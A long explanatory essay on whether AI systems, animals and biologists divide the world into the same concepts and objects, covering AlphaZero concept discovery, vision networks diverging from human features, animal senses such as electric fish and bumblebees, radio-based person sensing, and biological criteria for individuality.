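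## Concepts learned by systems that outperform people

A chess program receives the same board position and has the same aim as its human opponent, unlike a network trained on telescope images, which receives data that people's eyes can't detect and usually has a task that people don't. If the program and the person represent the game differently, the difference must come from how they learn or how well they play. Observers can therefore differ in ability as well as in grain, sensors and goals.

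### Clearer concepts, then stranger ones

*Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) describes a conjecture by Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, about how models' concepts change as the models become more capable. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger networks are harder to understand because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused approximations instead. Stronger networks have clearer concepts. For example, Olah found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected interpretability to keep improving until networks reached roughly human performance, and then to stop improving as they moved to concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien". Hubinger stresses that this is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

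Wentworth told Soto that he expects people can learn almost any natural abstraction once they attend to it. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they recognise it as a distinct kind of thing as soon as they see some. He thinks an AI system's unfamiliar concepts will mostly be like this. He makes an exception for a system with so much hardware that some of its concepts wouldn't fit in a human brain.

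These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because a concept can be alien either because people don't have it yet or because they couldn't learn it. Someone from the tropics may lack the concept of snow but could learn it. Hubinger adds that the decline at the end of Olah's trend may come from having an unaided person do the interpreting, and that a person assisted by AI systems might understand much more.

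In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth compares his views with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to be disastrous. Wentworth writes that if natural abstraction fails and superhuman AI systems have fundamentally alien concepts, a 99% probability of doom seems reasonable to him.

### New concepts from AlphaZero

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions and suggest moves, and a search procedure to explore how the game might continue. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that simple formulas could recover many human chess concepts from the trained network's activity. AlphaZero was trained without human games and was not rewarded for resembling people. This is good evidence of convergence without human examples, although AlphaZero and human players share the same rules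 and pieces.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have. They noted that a program can outplay people through sheer computing power, by reasoning in new ways with familiar knowledge, or by knowing something new. They wanted to find the last two advantages.

Their method compares the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with lines it considered and rejected. Each position along a line produces a list of numbers, z, in a given layer of the network. The method looks for a list of weights, v, that gives the preferred line a higher score at every step:

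v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every step t,

where zₜ⁺ comes from the preferred line and zₜ⁻ from a rejected one. Among the weights that satisfy these conditions, it picks those with the smallest total size, which tends to set most of them to zero. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

Suppose a layer has only three numbers, (4, 9, 2) in the preferred line and (4, 3, 6) in a rejected one. The concept can't depend on the first number alone, because it is the same in both. The concept could be a high second number, a low third number or some mixture. If another rejected line gives (4, 3, 1), the concept can't be a low third number alone. Schut and colleagues narrowed down the possibilities in this way, using many rejected lines that branched off at different moves.

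They then tested whether each candidate concept was teachable by training another AI player on positions that illustrated it and checking whether the player improved at similar positions. To test whether the concepts were new, they compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters and kept only concepts containing information specific to AlphaZero's games.

The researchers had a reason to expect something new in AlphaZero's games. They fed positions from its games and from human games into AlphaZero's network. In two late layers, the network's activity varied in more independent directions for AlphaZero's games, even though the positions themselves varied in fewer. But the network had trained only on its own games, so some of the difference may reflect familiarity. Grandmasters may also understand ideas that they rarely play.

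In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank and regroups on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and gives Black a chance to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, though they found it hard to name without oversimplifying.

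Four leading grandmasters tried to find the best moves in positions based on the selected concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves and tried more positions based on the same concepts. They found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans.

The experiment shows that people can learn a concept from examples even if it is missing from human games, as Wentworth would expect. It is weaker evidence of how many such concepts people could learn, because the researchers had discarded any that another AI player couldn't learn. Some of the discarded concepts may have been meaningless by-products of the method, but others may have been real and hard to teach. The players may also have partly learned AlphaZero's general style, because its choices counted as the correct answers.

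The new concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn which ideas belong with which kinds of position, whereas AlphaZero formed its own associations. If so, the grandmasters mostly had to learn when to use ideas they already knew.

### Human concepts in a network's deeper layers

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. In each layer, they tested whether probes could detect six human concepts, including knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to dislodge) and control of the centre. The probes were 70–85% accurate in early layers but only 50–65% by layer 15. The researchers describe this as a drift from human concepts to alien ones.

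A simpler explanation is that the deeper layers no longer need the information. A network has to turn a position into a move, and it can discard information about control of the centre after using it to compare moves. The probes show that human concepts become harder to read in the deeper layers, but don't identify any concepts that replace them. Testing Olah's conjecture would also require comparing weaker and stronger networks, not just the layers of one strong network.

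The same study tested Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting places so that memorised openings help little. For a network trained only on ordinary chess, the probes' accuracy on Chess960 fell sharply in the early layers and then stayed low. So at least some of the apparent agreement with people in ordinary chess may depend on familiar positions.

### Accurate vision with different features

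Researchers have compared many more networks in vision. For years, networks that were better at recognising objects were also better models of the primate brain. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that this relationship had reversed, in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*. They measured ability by ImageNet accuracy and compared it with three measures of similarity to primates.

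One measure was how well a network's activity predicts the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects. The best predictions improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy, when they explained around half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate networks, the predictions got worse. The same reversal appeared in recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of a picture. By this measure, a 2023 network that outperformed people on ImageNet was no closer to the monkey brain than a small network from 2019.

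The third measure is the most relevant to boundaries. In an online game, people highlighted the parts of a picture that were most useful for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these maps with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The closest match explained about half of the variation in the human maps, and more accurate networks matched the human maps less well. In an example from *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), people looked almost entirely at a hare's head, while a network relied on background features such as the grass.

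A network that recognises hares by the grass around them gains little from separating the two. The hare's edge is visible in the photographs, and the network may even represent it, but grass is enough to predict the label as long as most photographs show hares in fields. A network that also had to predict where the hare would run would need to distinguish it from the grass. As with Berke and colleagues' frog, a wider range of tasks would make the distinction useful.

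These results seem to support Olah's conjecture, since the networks became less like people around when they matched human accuracy. But to outperform people on ImageNet, a network has to predict labels that people assigned, and watermarks and backgrounds sometimes help it do so. Such clues can be specific to one collection of photographs. A concept like "has the watermark that often appears on pictures of this product" is easy for a person to understand but of little use elsewhere, so it is neither alien nor a good candidate for a natural abstraction.

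The divergence also depends on training. Linsley and colleagues' harmonization method trains a network to classify pictures while keeping its map of important pixels close to the human one. Harmonized networks made more human-like decisions and predicted neurons' responses better. The divergence is compatible with Raugel and colleagues' finding that training made networks more brain-like, because they compared networks before and after training, whereas Linsley and colleagues compared trained networks that differed in accuracy.

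### Levels of similarity that networks miss

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) asked whether networks group things as people do at different levels of generality. They showed people three pictures at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Some sets came from broadly different categories, some came from within one category, and some tested where one category ends and another begins. For a network, the odd one out is the picture whose representation is least similar to the other two. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

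The researchers then trained the networks to make more human-like judgements. They first adjusted the representations of an existing vision network to fit a set of human choices. This "teacher" network judged many new sets of three ImageNet pictures, and other networks learned to match its judgements. The table compares the networks' agreement with people before and after this training. The last column shows how reliably people agreed with one another.

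| Kind of comparison | Networks before | Networks after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| At the edge of a category | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

After training, networks could score higher than people because Muttenthaler and colleagues compared them with the majority's choice, which individuals often disagreed with.

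Before training on human-like judgements, many networks were good at telling neighbouring categories apart but poor at grouping categories together. One placed lizards near some plants and fruits, which have similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the training, it placed lizards near other animals. Larger general-purpose models had a similar weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025 that processes text and images, performed about as well as the better vision networks or slightly better, but much worse than the networks trained on human-like judgements.

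The researchers adjusted the teacher with only a linear transformation, which can rotate, stretch and shift the existing representations but can't add information to them. Its judgements then matched people's 61.7% of the time on a separate set, close to the limit of about 67% set by people's disagreements with one another. The network must already have contained much of the information needed to group lizards with animals, but little in its original training favoured making that grouping prominent.

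Human-like groupings also helped with other tasks. Accuracy improved after the training in 32 of 40 tests where a network had only one labelled example of each category. It also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because they tend to fool networks but not people. This suggests that the broad categories people use capture something useful and aren't just habit. However, people also chose the categories in these tests, so some of the advantage may come from matching the preferences of whoever wrote the labels.

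A lizard grouped with fruit looks more like the confused concepts that Olah attributes to weaker networks than like the clear but alien ones he expects beyond human ability. A network can therefore match people at naming the things in a photograph but be worse than them at organising those things. Olah's conjecture treats ability as a single scale, but the ability of these networks varies by task.

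### Pieces and labels supplied in advance

AlphaZero is the clearest case of a system that outperforms people, but it didn't have to discover that the pieces are separate units, because its input specifies which piece is on each square and the rules determine how each piece moves. It could still form larger units, as human players do when they treat a king and the pawns sheltering it as one defensive structure. Schut and colleagues' method wouldn't identify such a unit directly, because each concept gives a score to a whole position and doesn't mark out a group of pieces within it.

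The vision networks receive pixels, so they have more freedom in what they treat as one thing. But ImageNet training rewards correct labels, whether or not the network can locate the object's boundary. The human maps don't show that boundary either. Someone who recognises a hare by its head will highlight the head and leave out most of the body, even though they know the body is part of the hare.

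## Animals and machines with other senses

Animals learn without captions or a list of chess pieces, so any units they use come from their senses, needs and evolutionary history. A bee, for example, isn't told which parts of a meadow are flowers. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on, and Koepke and colleagues later applied it to vision and language networks.

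Uexküll's best-known example is a female tick waiting on a twig. She has no eyes, but she lets go when she smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off. If she lands on something warm, she crawls until she finds a bare patch, then bores in and drinks. If it is cold, she climbs back up and waits. She will drink any liquid at the right temperature, even through an artificial membrane.

A tick can find and bite a mammal without representing it as a mammal. Smell, warmth and hair occur together because they come from one animal, so for a biologist the mammal is a latent variable that explains the pattern. For the tick, each cue triggers one action, which usually brings her to the next cue, and she needn't remember the smell once she has dropped. Nothing in this sequence requires her to tell one deer from two standing together, or to treat what lies inside the boundary she pierces as one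 thing.

Another species could sense different properties, divide the world into different units, or find the same units by a different route, and evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. People often take the umwelt to mean the second, that other species live among different objects. Differences in the properties sensed are easy to find. The elephantnose fish can sense an object's electrical resistance and capacitance, which help it tell living things from lifeless ones. People can't sense either property, but a person and a fish may still agree about where a pebble ends.

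### Colonies and faces

Ants seem to draw the boundary around the colony, which they recognise by its odour. A waxy layer of hydrocarbons coats their bodies, and ants in the same colony carry a similar blend because they groom and feed one another. In 1999 Abraham Hefetz and colleagues transferred these hydrocarbons between colonies of a desert ant, *Cataglyphis niger*. Ants became more aggressive towards nestmates that carried another colony's blend, and less aggressive towards strangers that carried their own.

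Northern paper wasps (*Polistes fuscatus*) recognise one another individually. Several queens often share a nest, and a queen's rank affects how much she works and breeds, so the wasps benefit from telling each other apart. In 2002 Elizabeth Tibbetts painted over the yellow markings on some wasps and put paint on others without changing their pattern. Nestmates were more aggressive towards the wasps with altered markings until they got used to them. The altered wasps still belonged to the nest, so the aggression suggests that their nestmates had learned what each wasp looked like.

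Tibbetts and Michael Sheehan later trained wasps in a maze where one of two pictures marked the way to avoid an electric shock. Northern paper wasps learned to tell wasp faces apart faster and more accurately than they did simple patterns or pictures of faces without antennae. A related species whose faces vary little showed no such advantage.

Ants may not perceive colonies as units in the way that wasps perceive individuals. An ant that attacks a stranger grips a single body, so she must be able to find one, and colony odour may just be a property she notices in bodies, as a person might notice a uniform. Weaver ants provide better evidence that ants do perceive colonies. Philip Newey and colleagues found that these ants were more aggressive towards ants from neighbouring colonies than towards ants from distant ones, so they distinguish among foreign colonies as well as between nestmates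 and everyone else.

Some ants also recognise individuals when they have reason to. In the tropical species *Neoponera villosa*, unrelated queens sometimes start a nest together and establish which is dominant. Patrizia d'Ettorre and Jürgen Heinze separated such queens for a day and found they were less aggressive towards their former partners than towards unfamiliar queens of the same rank. A worker in a large colony can usually treat one nestmate like another, so she has less use for individual odours even if she can detect them. The contrast between ants and wasps may therefore depend more on which boundaries are useful than on which ones their senses can detect.

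### Bees that switch between sight and touch

An animal that recognises by touch something it has only seen must connect the two senses, whereas the tick need not connect its cues. Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka tested bumble bees for this ability using cubes and spheres (*Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses*, 2020). For each bee, one shape held sugar water and the other bitter quinine. Some bees learned which was which in the light, where they could see the shapes but not touch them because, Scientific American reported, a closed petri dish kept them off. Others learned in the dark, by touch.

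The researchers then tested bees in the light or the dark, covering all four combinations of training and test conditions. They measured how much time the bees spent at each shape. In every combination, the bees spent more time than expected by chance at the shape that had held sugar. Information about the shapes must therefore have passed between sight and touch in both directions.

A later analysis of the same data found that the bees spent a smaller share of their time at the right shape when they had to switch senses. This is some evidence against a single store of shapes that both senses use equally well. People can also need experience to connect sight and touch. Richard Held and colleagues tested five people within 48 hours of treatment for conditions, such as cataracts, that had left them without useful sight since birth. They could match objects using either sight or touch alone,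 but couldn't recognise by sight an object they had only felt. Three of them could about a week later, without having practised the task.

Bumblebees transfer some learned patterns between senses, but not all. *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns* reports that bees that had learned an arrangement of scented wells, such as a circle or a cross, then favoured the same arrangement in a visual pattern. *Cross-modal transfer in visual and nonvisual cues in bumblebees* found no transfer in either direction between visual and temperature patterns, although bees could learn both kinds.

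A bee could also tell the cube from the sphere without representing the whole cube as one thing, by learning that sugar goes with corners, which it can both see and feel. In Queen Mary University of London's *Bumblebees can experience an object using one sense and later recognise it*, Solvi cautioned that the result doesn't mean bees experience the world as people do.

### Two senses in one fish

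The elephantnose fish is a better test, because researchers can make its two senses disagree. An organ in its tail produces weak electric pulses, and receptors in its skin detect how nearby objects distort the electric field. Neuroscience News' *Small Brain* describes a 2016 experiment in which Sarah Schumacher and colleagues trained ten fish to swim towards either a sphere or a cuboid for a reward of insect larvae. They ruled out vision by working in darkness, and the electric sense by using objects with the same electrical properties as the water. Fish that learned the task with one sense could then do it with only the other.

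In a follow-up, *Electrosensory capture during multisensory discrimination of nearby objects*, Schumacher, Burt de Perera and von der Emde (2017) trained 18 more fish to choose a sphere over a cross or a cuboid. The table shows how each group performed under the conditions it was trained in.

| Senses available in training | Fish | Average days to learn | Correct choices after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
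| Both | 5 | 12.5 | 94.5% |
| Electric sense only | 5 | 16.2 | 89.8% |
| Vision only | 5 | 31.5 | 86.2% |
| Vision only, after surgery to stop the electric pulses | 3 | 6 | 85.3% |

Fish can evidently learn the shapes quickly by sight. Those with a working electric organ took about five times as long, probably because they had to learn to ignore an electric sense that detected only water where they saw an object.

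The researchers then tested the five fish trained with both senses on objects that they could see but not detect electrically. Three did no better than chance, and the other two chose correctly 74% and 68% of the time. Two of the three that had failed chose correctly 80% and 82% of the time after surgery stopped their electric pulses, so they had already been able to see the difference. In another test, the researchers put a clear plastic screen in front of each object, so that an intact fish saw a cross, for example, but electrically sensed a rectangle. All five fish failed this test.

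This interference suggests that the fish treats what it sees and what it senses electrically as information about one object in one place. If it tracked seen objects and electrically sensed objects separately, detecting nothing electrically shouldn't stop it from using its eyes. The fish could also just generally ignore vision at close range, but the transfer between senses in the earlier experiment makes the first explanation more plausible.

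However, fish that could use the electric sense seem to have recognised objects by specific features of their shape, while fish that relied on vision went by overall dimensions. The fish trust the electric sense within about two centimetres and rely mainly on their eyes further away. In a related experiment, fish trained with only electrical landmarks never learned to navigate by them, apparently because the sense's range is too short. A fish with only this sense might recognise every stone in its tank without knowing how the stones are arranged.

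Kuczaj, Solangi and colleagues (2008), in *Recognition and Discrimination of Human Actions*, report evidence that bottlenose dolphins can combine echolocation and vision to recognise what a person is doing. If so, animals can perceive people's movements through echolocation as well as through vision.

### Faster and slower observers

Observers also differ in how finely they divide time. Biologists measure this by *critical flicker fusion*, the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady. *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (Healy, McNally and colleagues, 2013) collects these rates for 34 vertebrates, measured from the animals' behaviour or from electrical recordings of the retina. The last column of the table shows how far a person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves between flashes at each rate.

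| Animal | Body mass | Flicker fusion (flashes per second) | Walker's movement between flashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| European eel | 71 g | 14 | 10 cm |
| Leatherback turtle | 354 kg | 15 | 9 cm |
| Human | 67 kg | 60 | 2.3 cm |
| American red squirrel | 215 g | 60 | 2.3 cm |
| Dog | 14 kg | 80 | 1.8 cm |
| Pigeon | 315 g | 100 | 1.4 cm |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | 216 g | 120 | 1.2 cm |

Healy and colleagues fitted a formula that accounts for 79% of the variation:

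flicker fusion ≈ 118.6 − 0.2 × mass in kilograms + 13.2 × log₁₀(resting metabolic rate in watts per gram), minus a further 41 for species active in dim light.

An extra 10 kilograms of body mass therefore lowers the rate by two flashes per second, and a tenfold increase in metabolic rate per gram raises it by about 13. For a person, the formula gives 66, close to the measured 60. It is less accurate for the two squirrels, which weigh the same and both live in bright light. The ground squirrel has a slower metabolism than the red squirrel, but its rate is twice as high.

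Very fast vision uses energy, and Healy and colleagues think that large animals can't turn quickly enough to benefit from it. More recent evidence suggests a larger role for how animals live. *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds* used a model based on the 2013 results to predict rates of 95 to 97 flashes per second for three small birds, but the birds resolved up to 145. Trinity College Dublin's *Some animals "see the world" more quickly than others* (2026) describes a study of 237 species, in which flying animals had rates roughly twice as high as non-flying ones. Predators that chase fast prey also had faster vision than animals that feed on slow or stationary food. The effect of size that the article reports is for aquatic species.

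These differences affect what an animal can follow. Healy and colleagues suggest that a short-eared owl may see a ground squirrel's zigzag run as a smoother path than another squirrel would. But none of the vertebrates in the table would have trouble tracking a walking person, who moves at most about a fifth of a body's width between flashes. The crown-of-thorns starfish might, because Lab Manager gives its rate as 0.7 flashes per second, and at that rate a walker moves two metres between flashes.

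A machine could see and think much faster than any animal. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, has used slow-motion film to suggest how people might appear to such a system. To a machine a thousand times as fast as a person, someone crossing a five-metre room would seem to take about an hour, and someone who sat down for ten minutes would seem to stay there for a week.

Seeing a person as almost still wouldn't by itself stop the machine from picking them out. People see trees as almost still and easily treat a tree as one thing. A single frame can show a body's outline, texture and, with an infrared camera, warmth. Movement would help less at first, because someone sitting in a chair is as still as the chair until they get up. But the machine could store frames and compare ones taken far apart in time.

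How far ahead the machine needs to predict matters more than how fast it sees. In a millisecond, a fast nerve signal travels about ten centimetres, and a pressure wave barely gets from head to foot. The brain can't affect the foot in that time, so the foot's own motion and the floor beneath it are better guides to where it will be next than the brain's activity is. An observer that needs to predict only the next millisecond therefore has little reason to treat the body as a unit, but even a very fast observer has a reason to if it needs to predict where the person will be in a minute.

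Flicker-fusion frequency measures how finely an animal's vision resolves changes over time, not how fast time feels to the animal. *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?* argues that if the two are related at all, they are probably related only in some species. Similarly, a fast processor connected to a slow camera would get no more detail than a slow processor would, and would spend most of its time waiting for the next frame.

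### People in radio signals

Engineers have built systems that find people without an ordinary camera. Radio waves near Wi-Fi frequencies pass through walls and reflect off bodies. In 2018 Mingmin Zhao, Dina Katabi and colleagues at MIT recorded people with a radio antenna and a camera at the same time. A vision network marked joints such as elbows and knees in the video, and a second network learned to predict their positions from the radio signal. On a scale from 0 to 100, the radio network scored 62.4 for accuracy and the vision network 68.8. The radio network still scored 58.1 when people were behind a wall, although none of its training examples included a wall. The researchers also used the radio data to identify which of 100 people they were observing, and were correct 83% of the time.

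A single radio snapshot doesn't usually show a whole person. At these wavelengths the body acts like a mirror, and many limbs reflect the signal away from the antenna. The network therefore combined about three seconds of signal.

In 2022 Jiaqi Geng, Dong Huang and Fernando De la Torre used ordinary Wi-Fi equipment to locate people, again training their network to copy a vision network. On a lenient measure of whether it had located each person, their network scored 87 out of 100 and the vision network scored 94. Its score fell to about 52 in a room layout it hadn't been trained on, which suggests that much of what it had learned was specific to particular rooms.

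Each pixel in an *event camera* registers only changes in brightness, with very precise timing. If the camera is fixed, a person who stands still disappears, and someone who moves only an arm to wave may appear as just that arm. In 2019 Enrico Calabrese and colleagues trained a network to locate people's joints from such recordings, with an average error of about eight centimetres. Their labels came from a motion-capture system, whose cameras follow markers attached to the body.

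The training labels in these three projects specified that there were people to find and which joints they had. The results show that an observer could find people in radio reflections or changes in brightness. They don't show that a network given only the raw signals would organise them by person.

A 2019 radar study by Peijun Zhao and colleagues at Oxford provides a partial answer. Their radar returned a sparse cloud of points from moving surfaces. They grouped nearby points with a standard clustering method and tracked each group over time, without using camera labels to form the groups. The system located people with a typical error of 16 centimetres. A network trained on labelled examples then identified which of 12 people a group belonged to with 89% accuracy.

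Even so, the researchers had built an assumption about human shape into the clustering method. Because people are taller than they are wide, the method gave less weight to differences in height when measuring the distance between two points. That setting could merge a person with a lamp hanging overhead, and it would work poorly for finding long, low animals such as crocodiles.

### Many signals at one scale

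Such different senses can find the same objects because many physical properties change together at the surface of a solid object. The object reflects light and sound, resists touch, and usually conducts electricity better or worse than the water around it. An observer that can detect any one of these changes can find much the same edge. Schumacher and colleagues had to make objects from a special gel to separate the visible edge from the electrical one, and they consider it extremely unlikely that a natural object would have the same conductivity as the surrounding water. This redundancy between senses is like the redundancy between patches of a moving chair, and it counts against the suggestion in Hoffman's interface theory that perceived objects may have no counterpart in the world.

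But the animals in these experiments live at roughly the same scale as people. A person is only about a hundred times as long as a bumblebee, and people, bees and elephantnose fish all have to avoid solid obstacles and find food they can handle. The machines also work at this scale. Engineers built them to find people, and their radio waves are between a few millimetres and about twelve centimetres long, which suits objects the size of a limb. Agreement among these observers is good evidence that different senses can find the same boundary around an object. It is much weaker evidence about observers at different scales, since none of these detects single molecules or whole economies. An observer that detects only payments, for example, can't use the fact that edges coincide at the skin, because it receives no signal from the skin.

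The tick, a few millimetres long, is the smallest animal considered here, and it shows the least sign of treating a mammal as one thing. Its size could explain this, but so could its few senses and few needs. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to study an equally small animal that benefits from recognising a particular host, such as a parasite that leaves after each meal and does better if it returns to the same body.

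## Where biology draws the line around an individual

Biologists who disagree over what counts as one organism are similar in size and senses, unlike a tick and a person, and differ mainly in what they want to explain. Their disputes therefore help show whether goals alone can change where observers draw a boundary.

In the early 1990s, a team found nearly identical genes in samples of a fungus from across a large area of Michigan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals*, the team argued that the samples belonged to a single individual, more than 1,500 years old and weighing over ten tons. Other scientists questioned this. Better measurements can show whether the fungus's threads connect, but they can't determine whether an individual needs shared genes, connected parts or the ability to reproduce as a whole.

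Looking is usually enough to pick out an individual horse or person, but the philosopher Thomas Pradeu points out that it isn't for aspens, fungi and slime moulds. His *What is An Organism?* (2010) cites David Hull's explanation that common sense about organisms reflects our own size, lifespan and senses.

### Three criteria

Evolutionary biologists need to count offspring, so they look for things that reproduce. An evolutionary individual belongs to a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in reproductive success. Genes, cells, bodies and some colonies all qualify, often one inside another. The difficulty is to tell reproduction from growth and a reproducing group from a crowd. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, proposes three features, each of which comes in degrees:

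- *Bottleneck*: the life cycle narrows to one cell or a few, so a mutation at that stage can affect everything that grows afterwards.
- *Germ line*: only some parts can give rise to a new whole. A skin cell that outgrows its neighbours gains nothing lasting, because it leaves no descendants in the next generation.
- *Integration*: the parts divide the work and depend on one another.

Some botanists have preferred a genetic criterion. In 1977 Daniel Janzen argued that all the dandelions descended from one sexually produced seed are parts of a single scattered plant, like a tree without a trunk. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, objects that bacteria would then hardly ever reproduce, since a dividing cell usually makes a near-copy of itself. The cells of one body are also not genetically identical. He estimates about 1.8 new mutations per cell division,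 so two cells each 40 divisions from their common ancestor should differ by about 144 mutations.

Physiologists want to explain how a living thing stays alive, so they look for parts that work together to maintain a whole while matter passes through it. This criterion fits the body whose water Yamada and colleagues measured, but it leaves unclear where an individual ends. In the sea squirt *Botryllus*, each small animal has its own membrane, yet the whole colony shares a network of blood vessels. People also depend on distant plants for oxygen. Godfrey-Smith answers that more distant things generally matter less to an organism's metabolism, so the organism's boundary is gradual rather than sharp.

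Pradeu proposes a more precise test, in which something is part of an organism if the immune system interacts with it and doesn't reject it, wherever it came from. Under this test, a kidney from an identical twin becomes part of the recipient. He argues that the test applies very widely, because immunologists have found immune systems in every organism they have checked, including insects and plants, and probably in single-celled organisms.

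This boundary can move. Pradeu (2019), in *Immunology and individuality*, suggests that the immune system attacks when the molecules it encounters change suddenly, and tolerates molecules that persist or change slowly. Microbes acquired early in life can then belong to the body, but by the same reasoning so might a chronic virus or a slow-growing tumour. *How many ways can you die?* adds that a nerve cell could count as part of someone today but not in a few months, if their immune system stopped tolerating it. *The immunological self* rejects immunological theories of the self as vague metaphors that give no valid criterion. That seems too harsh on Pradeu's version, since a surgeon can see whether a body rejects a graft. But a doctor treating a tumour that the immune system tolerates has good reason to use a different boundary.

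### An aspen, a siphonophore, an ant colony and a human

The criteria give roughly these answers for four cases. In the last column, the answers for the aspen and the siphonophore are inferences from Pradeu's rule.

| Case | Evolutionary | Physiological | Immunological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen clone | Stems and clone, both to a degree | The clone while its roots connect, though each stem is partly independent | Probably the connected clone |
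| Siphonophore | The colony | The colony, made of less independent animals | Probably the colony |
| Ant colony | The colony, and each ant to a lesser degree | Each ant | Each ant, with the microbes it tolerates |
| Human | The human, without most of the microbes | The human, arguably with some microbes | The human, with the microbes the body tolerates |

An aspen clone can look like hundreds of trees, but all of them grew from one root system. Each new stem starts from a piece of root, which is a wider bottleneck than the single cell an oak starts from. If stems differ in heritable ways that affect how many new stems they produce, natural selection can act on them. A geneticist estimating the clone's age has reason to treat it as one plant, whereas someone buying timber will count trunks. Cutting the roots between two halves of the clone would turn one physiological individual into two but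 leave its genes unchanged.

A siphonophore such as the Portuguese man o' war looks like a single jellyfish but consists of many small animals called zooids. It grows by budding from one fertilised egg, and different zooids specialise in floating, feeding or reproduction, so it has a narrow bottleneck and a division of reproductive labour, as a human body does. Biologists have long hesitated to call it one organism because they compare its zooids with similar animals that live alone in related species, a comparison that a swimmer who has been stung has no reason to make.

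In a typical ant colony, the queen lays the eggs and the workers raise them, so a worker's traits spread mainly through the colony's success. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* similarly describes honeybee hives as varying, producing new hives that resemble them, and containing bees, cells and chromosomes that each reproduce at their own level. But every ant has its own gut and immune system, and attacks on intruders with the wrong colony odour are at most analogous to immune rejection.

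Humans score highly on all three of Godfrey-Smith's features, and the criteria agree on nearly all of a human body apart from its microbes. The exceptions are fairly rare. A strict genetic criterion would count identical twins as one individual, though Godfrey-Smith notes that they deserve two votes. Some people, perhaps about one in a thousand by an estimate he reports, grew from two embryos that merged. Pregnancy is a more common and harder case. According to *Pregnant Females as Historical Individuals*, medicine generally counts two organisms but has no agreed stage at which the second begins.

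Biologists with different goals therefore agree far more on the boundary of a human than on that of an aspen. In humans, the boundaries given by shared ancestry, connected organs and immune tolerance mostly coincide at the skin, so observers usually find the same boundary whichever criterion they use. In the aspen, these criteria give different boundaries, so observers have to choose between them.

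### New units from old ones

Those properties coincide in animals partly because evolution brought them together. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry describe several events in which things that had reproduced separately became parts of a larger thing that reproduces as a whole. One cell swallowed another, whose descendants became mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy. In some lineages, cells stayed attached after dividing and formed bodies.

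The new unit also changes the units that compose it. Godfrey-Smith calls the cells in a human body partly "de-Darwinized": they still vary and divide, but competition among them has little long-term effect. The body grows from a single cell, so its cells have nearly the same genes. Most of them are also outside the germ line, so they have no descendants in the next generation. The shared genes also help an observer that detects molecules to distinguish the body from its surroundings.

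Researchers have watched an early stage of this process in yeast. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* traces it to the loss of one gene, *ACE2*, which leaves new cells attached to their mothers in branching clusters shaped like snowflakes. As a cluster grows, its cells push against one another until a branch snaps off and becomes a new cluster. All the cells in that branch descend from the cell at its base, so the life cycle already has a genetic bottleneck. A mutation soon ends up in clusters in which every cell carries it, and selection can act on the differences between those clusters and clusters that lack it. The branching shape is enough to suppress cheats, so the yeast needed no special machinery to do so.

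In a long-running experiment, researchers grew the yeast for 24 hours at a time, selected for clusters that sank quickly, and moved some of the culture to fresh liquid. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* reports that after 400 to 600 transfers, some clusters were 20,000 times as large as their ancestor and 10,000 times as tough. Their cells were less tightly packed, the bonds between cells were stronger, and the branches had grown around one another, so breaking a cluster meant breaking many bonds at once. Another kind of yeast, whose free cells stick together, reached visible size much more easily.

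*Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits* (2024) found that Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, can influence the form of the yeast clusters in heritable and useful ways. In 2025 Kai Tong, William Ratcliff and colleagues reported that the yeast doubled its genome within the first 50 days, which made the cells larger and longer, and kept the extra copies for the next 950 days. The route may be repeatable. In *Genomic sequencing reveals convergent adaptation during experimental evolution* (2024), Wang, Driscoll and Travisano selected for fast sinking in a yeast species separated from the first by more than 100 million years. It too became multicellular, through mutations in *ACE2* or a second gene.

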